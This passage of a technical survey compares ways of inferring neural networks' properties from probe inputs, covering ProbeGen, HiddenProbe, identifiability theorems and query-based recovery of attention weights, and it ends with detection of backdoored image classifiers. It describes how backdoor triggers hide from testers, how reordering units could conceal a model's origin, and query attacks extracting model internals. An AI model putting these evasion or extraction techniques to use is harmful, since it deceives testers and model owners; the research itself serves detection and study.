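Single-layer probing needs a model's weights, so it can't be used when the owner keeps them secret, whereas the finished probe inputs of Kahana and colleagues need only black-box access. But single-layer probing can handle files that are inconvenient to run, such as a LoRA file without its base model, or a model whose input format is undocumented.

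Probing a single layer also takes far less computation per model. According to Heo and colleagues, ProbeX needs about 97 million operations to process one weight matrix. A vision transformer like those in the Model Jungle has about 86 million weights and applies most of them to each of 197 pieces of an image, so running 128 probe images takes roughly 2 trillion multiplications, or 20,000 times as many. This comparison leaves out the search for a good layer. A transformer in the Model Jungle has 74 candidate layers, and training ProbeX takes up to ten minutes per layer, so trying them all could take about 12 hours per tree.

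There is little evidence about which approach is more accurate on large models. Heo and colleagues report lower scores for Kahana's method, ProbeGen, than for ProbeX, but they appear to have applied ProbeGen to single weight matrices. Shin and colleagues leave it out because it was designed for whole models.

The order of hidden units does not affect whole-model probing that uses outputs as responses. Single-layer probing handles reordering only in a weak sense, although Heo and colleagues write that probing methods handle it naturally. Swapping the two output units of the example matrix turns the response (1, 3) into (3, 1). The numbers move with the units, but the encoder relies on each unit having a fixed position, so its prediction can change. The method works within Model Trees because fine-tuning leaves the units in place. Someone who wanted to hide a model's origin could reorder its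 units before publishing it without changing its behaviour, and both the router and the predictor would probably fail.

The two approaches also miss different things. Whole-model probing misses behaviour that none of its inputs triggers, and it may get the same outputs from two networks that work differently inside. Single-layer probing can detect a change in the weights that no tested input would reveal, but only if the change is in the probed layer. If a developer fine-tunes only the final layer of a classifier, the earlier matrices do not change, so probing them will not show what the classifier learned from the fine-tuning. Even when the right layer is probed, a trace of dogs in its weights is evidence that the training data included dogs, but the classifier may still be bad at recognising them.

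## Do optimised inputs work better than random or natural ones?

Optimising the probe inputs takes most of the computation in whole-model probing. On most of their benchmarks, Kahana and colleagues go through the collection of training networks 30 times, so with 128 probe inputs each network processes 3,840 inputs, both forwards and backwards. With fixed probe inputs, each network processes 128 inputs once, and its responses can be stored and reused. Fixed inputs also make it possible to train a predictor on networks that offer only black-box access. Kahana and colleagues estimate that learning probe inputs takes about as much computation as training one of the networks, which they consider an obstacle for models the size of Stable Diffusion.

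Optimising inputs is worth the effort only if they work better than inputs that need no optimisation. Learned probes may not be clearly better, even though Han and colleagues describe a shift towards them from random or handcrafted ones. ProbeLog, a recent method for searching model collections, uses ordinary photographs.

The answer may also depend on how someone uses the inputs. A property predictor receives the responses as exact numbers, so it doesn't matter if the probe inputs look like static. Such inputs don't help an interpretability researcher, who looks at the inputs themselves, so the two uses need separate tests.

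### Four benchmarks and a measure of ranking

Kahana and colleagues used four collections of small networks. In two of these, each network is an implicit neural representation of one image, so a probe input is a pair of coordinates. The images are MNIST digits in one collection and Fashion-MNIST pictures of clothing in the other. The predictor has to identify the digit or the type of clothing.

The other two collections contain thousands of image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, each with three to five layers. The networks in CIFAR10-GS, the greyscale collection of Unterthiner and colleagues, all have the same architecture, while those in CIFAR10 Wild Park vary in architecture. For both collections, the predictor estimates each classifier's accuracy and is scored by Kendall's τ (tau), which measures how well the estimates rank the classifiers.

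τ is the number of pairs of classifiers that the predictor ranks in the right order, minus the number it ranks in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. Suppose four classifiers have accuracies of 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%, and the predictor estimates 25%, 38%, 35% and 60%. The estimates put five of the six pairs in the right order and reverse the middle two classifiers, so τ = (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67. A perfect ranking scores 1, a random one scores 0 on average, and a completely reversed one scores −1. Only the order counts, so a predictor that halved all its estimates would get the same τ.

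### Learned inputs against random ones

Kahana and colleagues first optimised the probe inputs' coordinates or pixels directly while training the predictor. This simple method did well against predictors that read weights. With 128 probe inputs, it identified the type of clothing 80.8% of the time, compared with 72.7% for Neural Graphs without probe features.

They then replaced the learned inputs with random ones and trained only the predictor. For the networks that store images, they drew random points with both coordinates between −1 and 1, the area the image normally covers. For the classifiers, they used pictures from Dead Leaves, a synthetic dataset of randomly overlapping shapes that look nothing like photographs. The table shows the results, along with those of ProbeGen, the improved method they developed later. The first two columns of scores are accuracies, and the last two are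 values of τ.

| Probe inputs | Number | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR10-GS | Wild Park |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directly optimised | 64 | 0.873 | 0.784 | 0.933 | 0.885 |
| Random | 64 | 0.899 | 0.832 | 0.918 | 0.882 |
| ProbeGen | 64 | 0.980 | 0.861 | 0.956 | 0.933 |
| Directly optimised | 128 | 0.955 | 0.808 | 0.936 | 0.889 |
| Random | 128 | 0.959 | 0.856 | 0.917 | 0.893 |
| ProbeGen | 128 | 0.984 | 0.877 | 0.957 | 0.932 |

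Whether directly optimised or random inputs worked better varied by dataset, although Kahana and colleagues call the synthetic inputs equally effective on their project page. On MNIST and Wild Park, the differences between the two were no larger than the variation between training runs. Random inputs were clearly better on Fashion-MNIST, by 4.8 points with either number of probe inputs, while directly optimised inputs were clearly better on CIFAR10-GS.

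The success of random inputs is less surprising if we return to networks of the form a·relu(x) + b·relu(−x). Any positive input and any negative input together determine a and b. Two random inputs between −1 and 1 fail if they share a sign, which happens half the time. With eight random inputs, the chance that they all share a sign is only 1 in 128.

In *Finite Probes Suffice*, Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues (2026) prove a much more general result for networks with smooth activation functions such as tanh. If a network has q weights and biases, almost any choice of 2q + 1 probe inputs is enough to determine the function it computes, so inputs drawn at random from a continuous range will work with probability 1. For a network with 4,970 weights and biases, like those of Unterthiner and colleagues, the guarantee requires 9,941 probe inputs. Optimising the inputs could therefore still help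 when there are only 64 or 128 of them. The theorem also doesn't cover relu networks.

### Why direct optimisation disappoints

Kahana and colleagues blame overfitting. The directly optimised images contain fine, almost adversarial patterns, which can produce very specific responses in the training networks without being useful for new ones. Overfitting is certainly possible, since 128 greyscale images of 32 by 32 pixels have about 131,000 adjustable values and the collections contain only thousands of networks. The gap between performance on training networks and on new ones was also largest when the optimiser adjusted the pixels directly.

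However, overfitting explains the results for image classifiers better than those for networks that store images. When the networks store images, 64 probe inputs have only 128 adjustable values in total, yet random inputs had their clearest win on Fashion-MNIST. On CIFAR10-GS, where each probe input has over a thousand adjustable values, direct optimisation won.

Pictures of the learned points for MNIST suggest another cause. Many of the points lie far outside the stored image, where training did not control the network's output. Gradient descent may have trouble bringing them back, just as it failed to move a single probe from 0.5 to the negative numbers in the earlier example with two tiny networks. The random points had the advantage of starting and staying inside the image.

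### A generator with no activation functions

ProbeGen doesn't adjust the probe inputs directly. It gives each one a short code zᵢ, a list of 32 learned numbers, and passes the code through a generator G that all the probe inputs share:

pᵢ = G(zᵢ).

The optimiser adjusts the codes, the generator and the predictor together. A change to the generator affects every probe input, so a pattern that is useful in one can spread to the others. For images, the generator is a stack of convolutional layers that each double the picture's width and height. A single value in an early layer therefore affects a patch of neighbouring pixels, which makes isolated specks less likely. For coordinates, the generator has two ordinary layers.

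The layers have no activation functions between them, so multiplying by a matrix W₁ and then by W₂ is the same as multiplying once by W₂W₁. The extra layer therefore doesn't let the generator produce anything new, but it changes which solution gradient descent finds. Kahana and colleagues cite a 2019 result by Arora and colleagues that training a stack of linear layers has a regularising effect, even though the training objective contains no regularisation term.

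A small calculation shows how this can happen. Let s = uv be the strength of some pattern in the probe inputs, where u and v are weights in two successive layers. By the chain rule, the slope of the error for u is v times the slope for s, and the slope for v is u times the slope for s. Suppose a strong pattern has u = v = 1, a weak one has u = v = 0.1, and strengthening either would reduce the error equally, with a slope of −1 for s. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step raises both weights of the strong pattern to 1.1, so its strength rises from 1 to 1.21. The same step raises both weights of the weak pattern to 0.11, so its strength rises only from 0.01 to 0.0121. Optimising s directly would have raised both strengths by 0.1. The stacked layers therefore favour a few strong patterns, while the many faint ones that happen to suit the training networks hardly grow.

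ProbeGen beat both directly optimised and random inputs on all four benchmarks, with an accuracy of 0.877 on Fashion-MNIST and a τ of about 0.93 on Wild Park. If there are no ties, that τ means the predictor misorders about one pair of classifiers in 30, compared with one in 18 for the best result from direct optimisation.

Kahana and colleagues also tested which parts of the generator's design matter. Putting activation functions between its layers increased overfitting and lowered the scores. Replacing the convolutional layers with fully connected ones, which can produce a wider range of images, lowered the scores too. A fully connected generator as large as the original overfitted so badly that they had to use a smaller one for the comparison. In each case the more restricted generator did better. A further control, using images from an untrained convolutional generator as probe inputs,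 would show how much of the benefit comes from the images' structure alone.

ProbeGen's points for the MNIST networks mostly fall on or near the digit, and a person can often recognise the digit from them, although they cover less than 20% of the image. Its probe images for the CIFAR-10 classifiers mean nothing to people, but the classifiers' responses are easier to understand. Accurate classifiers give nearly all their probability to a few classes, while poor ones spread it more evenly. A predictor that received only the entropy of each response, a measure of this spread, still reached a τ of 0.877 on Wild Park. A classifier's confidence on unfamiliar images therefore seems to carry much of the information about its accuracy. Many different images could reveal that confidence, which may be why the Dead Leaves pictures did as well as directly optimised ones on Wild Park.

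### How many random inputs an optimised one replaces

One way to measure the benefit of optimising inputs is to count how many random inputs would perform as well. On Wild Park, ProbeGen reached a τ of 0.926 with 16 probe inputs, while 128 random ones gave 0.893. On Fashion-MNIST, 64 ProbeGen inputs (0.861) were about as good as 128 random ones (0.856), and 32 were worse (0.844). Each ProbeGen input therefore replaced more than eight random ones on Wild Park, but only about two on Fashion-MNIST.

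Saving 64 inputs hardly matters when a network can process them in a fraction of a second, so anyone working with the Fashion-MNIST networks could reasonably skip the optimisation and use more random points. The saving matters more when each query to a commercial service costs money. ProbeGen's lead over random inputs also shrank on three of the four benchmarks when the number of probe inputs doubled. The largest drop was on MNIST, from 8.1 points to 2.5.

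The much larger savings in computation that Kahana and colleagues report come from comparing ProbeGen with methods such as Neural Graphs. For a batch of 64 networks and 128 probe inputs, Neural Graphs needs 63.4 billion arithmetic operations on MNIST and 94.56 billion on CIFAR10-GS, while ProbeGen needs 0.02 billion and 3.41 billion. These savings are not a reason to optimise the inputs, because a predictor with 128 random inputs would run the same networks on the same number of inputs and so need as little computation as ProbeGen.

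In later results, ProbeGen doesn't always beat methods that read weights. Sarangi and colleagues list a τ of 0.873 for ProbeGen on classifiers trained on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, compared with 0.931 for Neural Functional Networks. In their results for small transformers that classify digits and news articles, ProbeGen reached 0.898 and 0.885, above StatNN's 0.881 and 0.841 but below the best weight-reading method's 0.911 and 0.914. These comparisons don't show whether random inputs would have done as well as ProbeGen.

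Kahana and colleagues did not try natural images because they assumed no knowledge of the networks' training data. Oh and colleagues did try them, and images they optimised directly, without a generator, beat natural ones by nearly seven points, so direct optimisation doesn't always fail. Starting from natural images and an already trained predictor may have helped it avoid the bad starting points that seem to have hurt it elsewhere.

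### Tests with human readers

Olah and colleagues prefer optimised images to photographs because they isolate what activates a unit. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested whether optimised images help people predict what a unit will do.

Each unit was a channel of GoogLeNet, with its activations averaged over the whole image. In each trial, a participant saw nine reference images that activate the unit strongly and nine that activate it weakly. These were either feature visualisations, made with the method of Olah and colleagues, or photographs from ImageNet. The participant then tried to pick which of two new photographs activates the unit strongly. Guessing would be right half the time.

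The ten participants in the first experiment chose correctly 82% of the time with optimised images and 92% of the time with photographs. Without any reference images, they did little better than guessing. With photographs, they were also more confident and gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster. In a second experiment, with 23 participants, the scores were 72% with optimised images and 91% with photographs. When participants saw only one strongly activating image, the scores were 64% and 73%. Experts did no better than lay people, and using units that researchers had picked for their clear visualisations made no significant difference.

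Photographs may have an unfair advantage when the test images are also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that interpretability research is mainly about how units behave on natural inputs, and that the freedom to depart from natural images is supposed to be a strength of feature visualisation. This is a fair answer if the aim is to predict which photographs will activate a unit, but it doesn't show that the participants understood why they do. If a unit responds to sand and all the reference photographs show bulldogs on beaches, someone who thinks the unit detects bulldogs will still pick the right photograph whenever one of the two test images shows a bulldog on a beach.

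*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) describes a test that participants couldn't solve by judging overall resemblance. The researchers took a photograph that strongly activates a unit and made two copies, each with a square patch covering a different part. One patch reduced the activation as much as possible, and the other as little as possible. Participants had to pick the copy that activated the unit more. Since both copies came from the same photograph, participants needed to know which part of it mattered to the unit.

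Five groups of 50 online participants took the test, four with different kinds of reference image and one with none. Participants who saw optimised images were right 67% of the time. Those who saw photographs, a mixture of both, or photographs with everything except the most important patch blurred were right between 66% and 67% of the time. The group with no reference images scored 60%. Two of the researchers also took the test and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the online participants, so carelessness does not explain the low scores.

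Photographs lost their ten-point lead when the task was to find the part of an image that matters, but optimised images did not gain a lead either. None of the reference images helped much. Always choosing the copy in which the main object is visible gives 63%, and so does always choosing the copy that leaves the more varied region uncovered.

The test may be too hard to show which kind of image is better. The blurred photographs directly show which patch matters most, yet performance with them was no better than with ordinary ones. For most units, performance was close to guessing or slightly above it, though it tended to be better when the two patches had very different effects on the activation. Zimmermann and colleagues also note that a square of fixed size can't cover every relevant feature precisely. Their result is good evidence against a large advantage for optimised images, but the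 test could have missed a small one. Both studies also used a single network and a single visualisation method.

Another possibility is that new images are most useful when the person or program studying a unit can choose them. MAIA, for example, did worse when it couldn't generate images to test its guesses. The human participants could only look at the images they were given.

### An experiment on large networks

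The main evidence missing for property predictors is a comparison of random, natural and optimised inputs on large networks. This would need several hundred vision transformers trained with different settings on the same list of classes. The Model Jungle is unsuitable in its current form because its classifiers learned different sets of classes, and ProbeGen requires each output to have the same meaning in every network.

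The researchers would train predictors with 16, 64 and 256 probe inputs of each kind: noise, synthetic pictures, unrelated photographs, photographs of the classes themselves, directly optimised images, and images from a generator. They should draw many random and natural sets, as Oh and colleagues did, to measure how much the results depend on which inputs are drawn. They should also compare the methods at equal total computation, because skipping the optimisation leaves computation for more probe inputs.

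The computation would take a modern graphics card a few hours. Running 128 images through one vision transformer takes about 2 trillion multiplications, and working backwards to the pixels takes roughly as many again, so 30 passes through each of 700 networks would take about 8 × 10¹⁶. Photographs of the classes themselves would probably be the hardest inputs to beat, since they test a classifier on the task it is supposed to perform. They are also the inputs that someone with an undocumented model is least likely to have.

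## Are final outputs enough to determine what a network does?

Better probe inputs help only if the network's responses contain the information we need. ProbeGen records only a network's final outputs. These may be enough, because an architecture restricts which functions a network can compute, so a few outputs may determine the whole function. For example, if a network can compute only straight lines, its outputs at two points determine its output everywhere.

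One objection is that two networks may agree on every probe input and still differ on other inputs. Another is that they may agree on every possible input but compute the function in different ways. Suppose we add two hidden units that both compute relu(x − 1) to the small network from earlier, and give them output weights of 5 and −5. Their contributions always cancel, so adding them doesn't change the network's output for any input. We would have to look inside the network to find that both new units have an activation of 2 at x = 3.

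No method that uses only outputs can overcome the second objection, but how much this matters depends on the property. Two networks that compute the same function must have the same accuracy, but one may have trained for twice as long. Sarangi and colleagues consider only properties that depend on the function, so the first objection remains, as a mathematical question.

### Smooth networks

Their main theorem, which requires 2q + 1 probe inputs for a network with q parameters, applies to analytic networks. A function is analytic if it equals a power series near each point. The activation functions tanh, sigmoid, SiLU and sine are analytic, but ReLU isn't, because it has a corner at zero. Two analytic functions that agree on an interval, however short, agree everywhere, so a difference between them can't be confined to one region.

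The number 2q + 1 comes from comparing networks in pairs. Two networks are described by 2q numbers. Pairs that agree on one probe input satisfy an equation, which usually removes one dimension from the set of possible pairs, just as one equation in three unknowns describes a surface. Roughly speaking, after 2q inputs only isolated pairs of networks that compute different functions still agree, and one more input separates those.

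Networks that compute sin(ax), with a single weight a, show why both the number and the choice of inputs matter. Here q = 1, so the theorem requires three inputs. Two are never enough. For example, the weights 4π/3 and −2π/3 both give −0.87 at input 1 and 0 at input 1.5, but at input 0.5 the first gives 0.87 and the second gives −0.87. Three inputs drawn at random from a continuous range will identify the function with probability 1, but the inputs 1, 2 and 3 will not, because adding 2π to a leaves the output unchanged at every whole number.

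The general guarantee is close to the best possible. For networks with one hidden layer and sine activations, Sarangi and colleagues construct whole regions of probe sets with 2q − 2 inputs that cannot distinguish some pair of networks.

The theorem has little practical use for a large model. A model with 7 billion parameters would need just over 14 billion inputs, which would take 162 days at 1,000 inputs per second. The theorem also assumes that the architecture is known, the outputs are exact, and the inputs can take any real values, whereas users of a language model can usually send only text. Someone with all the outputs would still need a way to find the function that matches them.

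Nobody needs to distinguish a model from every possible setting of its weights. If it must be one of 1,000 known models that all behave differently, 999 inputs are enough to identify it, whatever the size of the models. This follows from a bound that Herrmann and colleagues prove for finite sets.

### How much hidden activations add

Someone who can record hidden activations needs far fewer inputs. Take a unit that computes tanh(wx + b). If its activation is 0.462 at x = 0, then b = 0.5, because tanh(0.5) = 0.462. If its activation is 0.964 at x = 1, then w + b = 2, so w = 1.5. Two inputs were enough because the unit has two unknowns and the activation function can be inverted.

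The same method works layer by layer in an ordinary fully connected network. A unit that receives 100 values has 100 weights and a bias, so 101 inputs provide enough equations to find them all. Sarangi and colleagues prove that, for almost all settings of the weights, one more input than the width of the widest layer is enough to determine the weights themselves as well as the function.

The theorem requires an activation function that is analytic, not a polynomial, and injective, meaning it never gives the same value for two different inputs. Tanh and sigmoid qualify, but sine doesn't. "Almost all" excludes special cases such as a hidden unit whose incoming weights are all zero. Its activation is constant, so its effect on the next layer can't be distinguished from that of a bias.

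A tanh network with 10 inputs, two hidden layers of 100 units and one output has 11,301 parameters. The theorem for final outputs therefore requires 22,603 probe inputs, while the theorem for hidden activations requires only 101. However, each of those 101 inputs produces 201 recorded values, or 20,301 in total. Using hidden activations therefore takes far fewer runs of the network, but the number of recorded values is about the same.

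Without an injective activation function, most of the saving in inputs disappears. For analytic networks in general, the guarantee with hidden activations requires q + 1 inputs, plus one for each parameter in the largest layer, which would be 21,402 inputs in this example.

Sarangi and colleagues also analyse attention, the part of a transformer that combines information across tokens (vectors that represent words or image patches). An attention head scores every token against the current one, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes a weighted average. For a stack of attention layers with token vectors of length d and at most h heads per layer, d(2h + 1) + 1 inputs are enough to identify the function of every layer, for almost all settings of the network's weights.

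With vectors of length 768 and 12 heads, the theorem uses 19,201 short token sequences, regardless of the number of layers. The guarantee based on final outputs would require about 54 million inputs for 12 such layers. The smaller number depends on recording the complete output of every layer and choosing suitable sequence lengths. The theorem also leaves out the feed-forward and normalisation layers in real transformers.

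### Why relu networks escape exact identification

Many networks use relu, for which no finite number of probe inputs is enough. Suppose the probe inputs are 0, 0.5 and 1, and a network computes

g(x) = relu(x − 0.1) − 2·relu(x − 0.2) + relu(x − 0.3).

The network f(x) = ReLU(x − 0.1) − 2 ReLU(x − 0.2) + ReLU(x − 0.3) outputs zero at the probe inputs 0, 0.5 and 1. At 0, all three terms are zero. At 0.5 the output is 0.4 − 0.6 + 0.2 = 0, and at 1 it is 0.9 − 1.6 + 0.7 = 0. Between 0.1 and 0.3, however, the graph is a small triangle that peaks at 0.1 when x = 0.2, and it is zero everywhere else. Doubling the output weights gives a second network that peaks at 0.2 but still outputs zero at all three probe inputs. No finite number of probe inputs is enough to rule out such pairs of networks, because a narrower triangle will always fit between the inputs.

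Recording hidden activations doesn't distinguish the two networks either. Doubling the output weights leaves the three hidden units unchanged, so their activations are identical on every input. The networks' outputs differ only inside the triangle.

In practice, smooth networks have nearly the same problem. The function tanh(200(x − 0.1)) − tanh(200(x − 0.3)) is almost exactly 2 at x = 0.2, but at 0, 0.5 and 1 it is less than 10⁻¹⁷, which ordinary 64-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. So although the theorem depends on the difference between analytic and relu networks, that difference may not show up in computed outputs.

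For ReLU networks, Sarangi and colleagues replace exact identification with an approximate guarantee. They assume that the parameters and inputs lie within fixed bounds and that the probe inputs are drawn at random from some distribution. With enough probe inputs, there is a high probability that every network that has the target's architecture and matches its outputs on all of them also matches it on all but a small fraction of the distribution.

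In the triangle example, the networks g and 2g differ on the interval from 0.1 to 0.3, which is a fifth of the range from 0 to 1. Twenty random inputs would all miss that interval only about 1% of the time.

If one particular alternative network differs on 1% of inputs, 500 random inputs would reveal the difference more than 99% of the time. The full guarantee requires many more inputs, because it has to rule out every possible alternative at once. Suppose the network with two hidden layers of 100 units used relu, and we wanted 99% confidence that any matching network disagreed on at most 1% of inputs. The published formula requires about 320 million random inputs if we compare final outputs, or 96 million if we compare hidden activations. These numbers are sufficient but may be much larger than necessary.

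Even a guarantee of 99% agreement holds only over the distribution the probe inputs were drawn from. If someone tests an image classifier on random photographs, the guarantee doesn't cover images containing the pattern that triggers a backdoor.

### Recovering attention weights from outputs

The theorem for final outputs allows almost any inputs, but inputs designed for a particular architecture can work better. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple procedure for recovering a single attention head from its outputs. It reduces the head to a matrix W, which determines the scores, and a vector v, which determines each token's value. The head's output is a single number, the weighted average of these values.

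When each token is a single number, W and v are also single numbers. Suppose v = 2 and W = 1.10, the natural logarithm of 3.

1. The researcher sends the single token 1. It receives all the weight, so the output is 1 × v = 2, which reveals v.
2. The researcher sends the tokens 2 and 1, whose values are now known to be 4 and 2. The output is 3.5, so the first token must have a weight of 0.75 and the second a weight of 0.25.
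3. The logarithm of 0.75/0.25 is 1.10. This is the difference between the two scores, which equals W × (2 − 1), so W = 1.10.

For token vectors of length d, the procedure takes d queries to recover v and d² to recover W, which is one query per parameter. v must have at least one nonzero entry, since otherwise the output is always zero. The procedure can handle small errors in the outputs if W isn't too large and the nonzero entries of v aren't too close to zero. If a relu layer without biases follows the attention head, the researcher can send each sequence twice, the second time with every sign reversed, and subtract the second output from the first. This removes the relu, because relu(u) − relu(−u) = u.

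With several heads, the outputs no longer uniquely determine the weights. If two heads use the same matrix W, their value vectors affect the output only through their sum. For example, values of 1 and 3 give the same output as values of 2 and 2 for every query. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries*, treat such heads as one and recover the combined head.

Their method also has to separate the contributions of heads with different matrices, because the output is the sum of them all. It does this by repeating a token. In the example, one token of 2 followed by m tokens of 1 gives an output of 2 + 6/(m + 3). The second term is 1.5 when m = 1 and 1.2 when m = 2. Each additional head adds another fraction of the form cr/(m + r), with its own c and r, and the outputs for 2H different values of m are enough to separate H heads. Further queries determine which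 contributions come from the same head.

Recovering H heads takes 4Hd² − 2H + 1 queries, all of which the researcher can write down in advance. The largest layer Kim and Kim tested had 132,096 parameters and took 524,273 queries. With outputs accurate to 180 digits, the method recovered every head in every test.

The method became much less reliable when Kim and Kim rounded only the outputs to the usual 64-bit format, which has about 16 digits. For tokens of length 3, it recovered all the weights to within 0.01 in 99 of 100 layers with two heads, one of 100 layers with four heads (just 48 parameters per layer), and none of 100 layers with eight heads. Different queries might work better with rounded outputs, but these results show that outputs can determine a function in theory while revealing very little about its weights in practice.

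These theorems cover one or two layers whose inputs can be any vectors. Bhattamishra and colleagues contrast their work with a 2024 attack on production language models by Carlini and colleagues. That attack worked under more realistic conditions but recovered only limited information, such as a model's width and its embedding matrix.

### Predicting properties instead of recovering functions

Sarangi and colleagues use their identification theorems to prove a result they call universality. For an analytic architecture with bounded inputs and parameters, a sufficiently large predictor can estimate any continuous property of the function as closely as desired from the outputs on 2q + 1 probe inputs, without having to recover the whole function. This is possible because different functions give different lists of outputs, so those outputs determine the property.

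Herrmann and colleagues are also correct when they state that probing encoders are not universal. They mean that probing can't represent every function of the weights, while Sarangi and colleagues consider only properties of the function that the weights define.

"Continuous" means that a small change in the network's outputs causes only a small change in the property. Accuracy isn't quite continuous, because a tiny change in two nearly equal logits can turn a right answer into a wrong one. The theorem also gives no bound on the size of the predictor or the number of labelled networks needed to train it.

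To test whether hidden activations help in practice, Sarangi and colleagues built a predictor called HiddenProbe. Like ProbeGen, it learns a fixed set of probe inputs, normally 128. It describes each hidden unit by its responses to all of these inputs and treats the descriptions from one layer as an unordered set, so reordering the units within a layer doesn't affect the prediction. It keeps the final outputs in their original order and combines them with the layer descriptions to make its prediction. For transformers, HiddenProbe records the output of every block and uses probe sequences of different lengths.

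The table compares HiddenProbe with ProbeGen and the best competing weight-based method, which in some cases also uses probe inputs. The first four rows show how accurately each method identifies what kind of image a network stores. The rest show Kendall's τ for ranking networks by accuracy.

| Networks | HiddenProbe | ProbeGen | Best method that uses weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored images, MNIST | 0.986 | 0.984 | 0.976 |
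| Stored images, Fashion-MNIST | 0.886 | 0.877 | 0.808 |
| Stored images, CIFAR-10 | 0.580 | 0.570 | 0.388 |
| Stored images, CIFAR-10 with augmented views | 0.606 | 0.563 | 0.634 |
| Classifiers, MNIST | 0.966 | 0.954 | 0.942 |
| Classifiers, Fashion-MNIST | 0.957 | 0.947 | 0.935 |
| Classifiers, SVHN | 0.957 | 0.873 | 0.931 |
| Classifiers, CIFAR10 Wild Park | 0.940 | 0.932 | 0.885 |
| Classifiers, CIFAR10-GS | 0.965 | 0.957 | 0.941 |
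| Transformers, MNIST | 0.920 | 0.898 | 0.911 |
| Transformers, AGNews | 0.916 | 0.885 | 0.914 |

HiddenProbe beat ProbeGen on all 11 benchmarks, but by widely varying margins. On SVHN, τ rose from 0.873 to 0.957, so HiddenProbe misordered about one pair of classifiers in 47, compared with one in 16 for ProbeGen. The gain on stored Fashion-MNIST images was less than one percentage point, not much larger than the uncertainty in the two scores. On AGNews, a collection of news articles, HiddenProbe was clearly better than ProbeGen but practically tied with the best method that uses weights.

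Neural Functional Transformers, a method that reads weights, scored highest on the CIFAR-10 collection with augmented views, at 0.634 compared with 0.606 for HiddenProbe. Weight-reading methods may benefit more from augmentation because they have to learn from examples how different weights can represent similar images. Adding the augmented views raised ScaleGMN's accuracy from 0.388 to 0.570 but hardly changed ProbeGen's.

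All of the networks were small. Those that store images, for example, have two hidden layers of 32 units. Sarangi and colleagues leave larger models, such as language models, to future work. They took the scores of competing methods from earlier papers, so differences in training may account for some of the smaller gaps in score.

Final outputs contain the necessary information, even though HiddenProbe scores higher than ProbeGen. A classifier's accuracy depends on its outputs on test images, and a network that stores an image reproduces it through its outputs. On SVHN, anyone with enough labelled pictures of house numbers could measure the classifiers' accuracy from their outputs alone. ProbeGen's lower score must therefore come from the number or choice of its inputs, or from the difficulty of training its predictor.

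HiddenProbe also records much more data from each input. For a network that stores a colour image, it records 64 hidden values and three outputs, while ProbeGen records only the three outputs. Sarangi and colleagues found that HiddenProbe often matched ProbeGen with at most half as many probe inputs, but even with fewer inputs it had far more recorded values.

### Experiments that could settle the practical question

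A fairer comparison would record the same number of values with both methods. On the networks that store colour images, ProbeGen would need about 2,900 probe inputs to collect as many values as HiddenProbe does with 128. Sarangi and colleagues tried at most 256, but these networks are small enough that using 2,900 would be practical. If ProbeGen then did as well as HiddenProbe, the advantage of hidden activations would be that they require fewer runs of the network. If it still did worse, hidden activations would probably be easier to learn from than outputs.

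Researchers should repeat the comparison on networks with tens of millions of parameters, because the benefit of hidden activations may change with size. They could use random probe inputs as well as learned ones, to separate the value of the activations from the quality of the optimisation.

Testing the second objection requires a different experiment, because every property in the table depends only on a network's function. Researchers could train several hundred classifiers on labelled photographs, train a copy of each to reproduce its outputs, and then test whether a predictor can tell the originals from the copies. If the copies were close enough, a predictor given only outputs would do little better than guessing. One given hidden activations or weights might still succeed, because training on labels and training on another network's outputs could leave different traces in them.

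## Can probe inputs expose a hidden backdoor?

Unlike most people who train image classifiers, someone who plants a backdoor, or trojan, is trying to hide the classifier's behaviour from testers. In a common example, a traffic-sign classifier recognises stop signs correctly unless they have a certain sticker on them, in which case it labels them as speed limit signs. On any test set without the sticker, it does as well as a clean classifier.

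The relu example in the previous section had a narrow triangle between the probe inputs. A backdoor is similar, except that its maker chooses where to put it. Suppose the trigger is a white square of 4 by 4 pixels in the corner of a black-and-white image. A tester doesn't know the square's size, position or colour, and all 16 of those pixels are white in only one of every 65,536 random images, on average.

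A probe input may only need to resemble a backdoor's trigger to expose it, because training usually makes a network respond to more than the exact trigger. *TokenScanner* (2026) describes a search through the whole vocabulary of image generators for words that set off a backdoor. Most fragments of a trigger also set off the backdoor, as did most of the high-ranked words that the generator represents similarly to the trigger.

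### Learned inputs and a classifier of models

One approach treats the backdoor as another property to predict. In *Universal Litmus Patterns*, Kolouri, Saha and colleagues (2019) trained between 1,000 and 2,000 image classifiers for each of several tests, about half of them with a backdoor. They then jointly optimised up to ten probe images and a simple classifier that labels each network clean or backdoored from its logits on those images. The objective penalised differences between neighbouring pixels in the images. They used small patches as triggers, ten for training and ten others for testing.

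The table shows the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen backdoored network higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5. Neural Cleanse searches for the trigger itself, and Kolouri and colleagues used their own modified version of it.

| Networks | 10 noise images | 10 litmus patterns | Modified Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
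| MNIST digits | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| Traffic signs, VGG design | 0.54 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| Traffic signs, ResNet design | 0.58 | 0.96 | not tested |
| Tiny-ImageNet photographs | 0.54 | 0.92 | not tested |

Optimised inputs outperform random ones by far more here than in the accuracy benchmarks of Kahana and colleagues, probably because a trigger affects only a few images. Kolouri and colleagues suggest that each litmus pattern comes to contain many possible triggers, so a backdoored network will probably react to some part of it.

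Checking a traffic-sign network with the patterns took about 20 milliseconds, compared with 30 minutes for the modified Neural Cleanse. However, detection depends on the backdoors the patterns were optimised for. When Kolouri and colleagues trained five patterns on traffic-sign networks with 7-by-7 triggers and tested them on networks with 5-by-5 triggers, the AUC was 0.83.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, tried to reduce this dependence by training on a much wider range of backdoors. Their method, Meta Neural Trojan Detection (MNTD), describes a triggered input as

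x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·((1 − α)·t + α·x),

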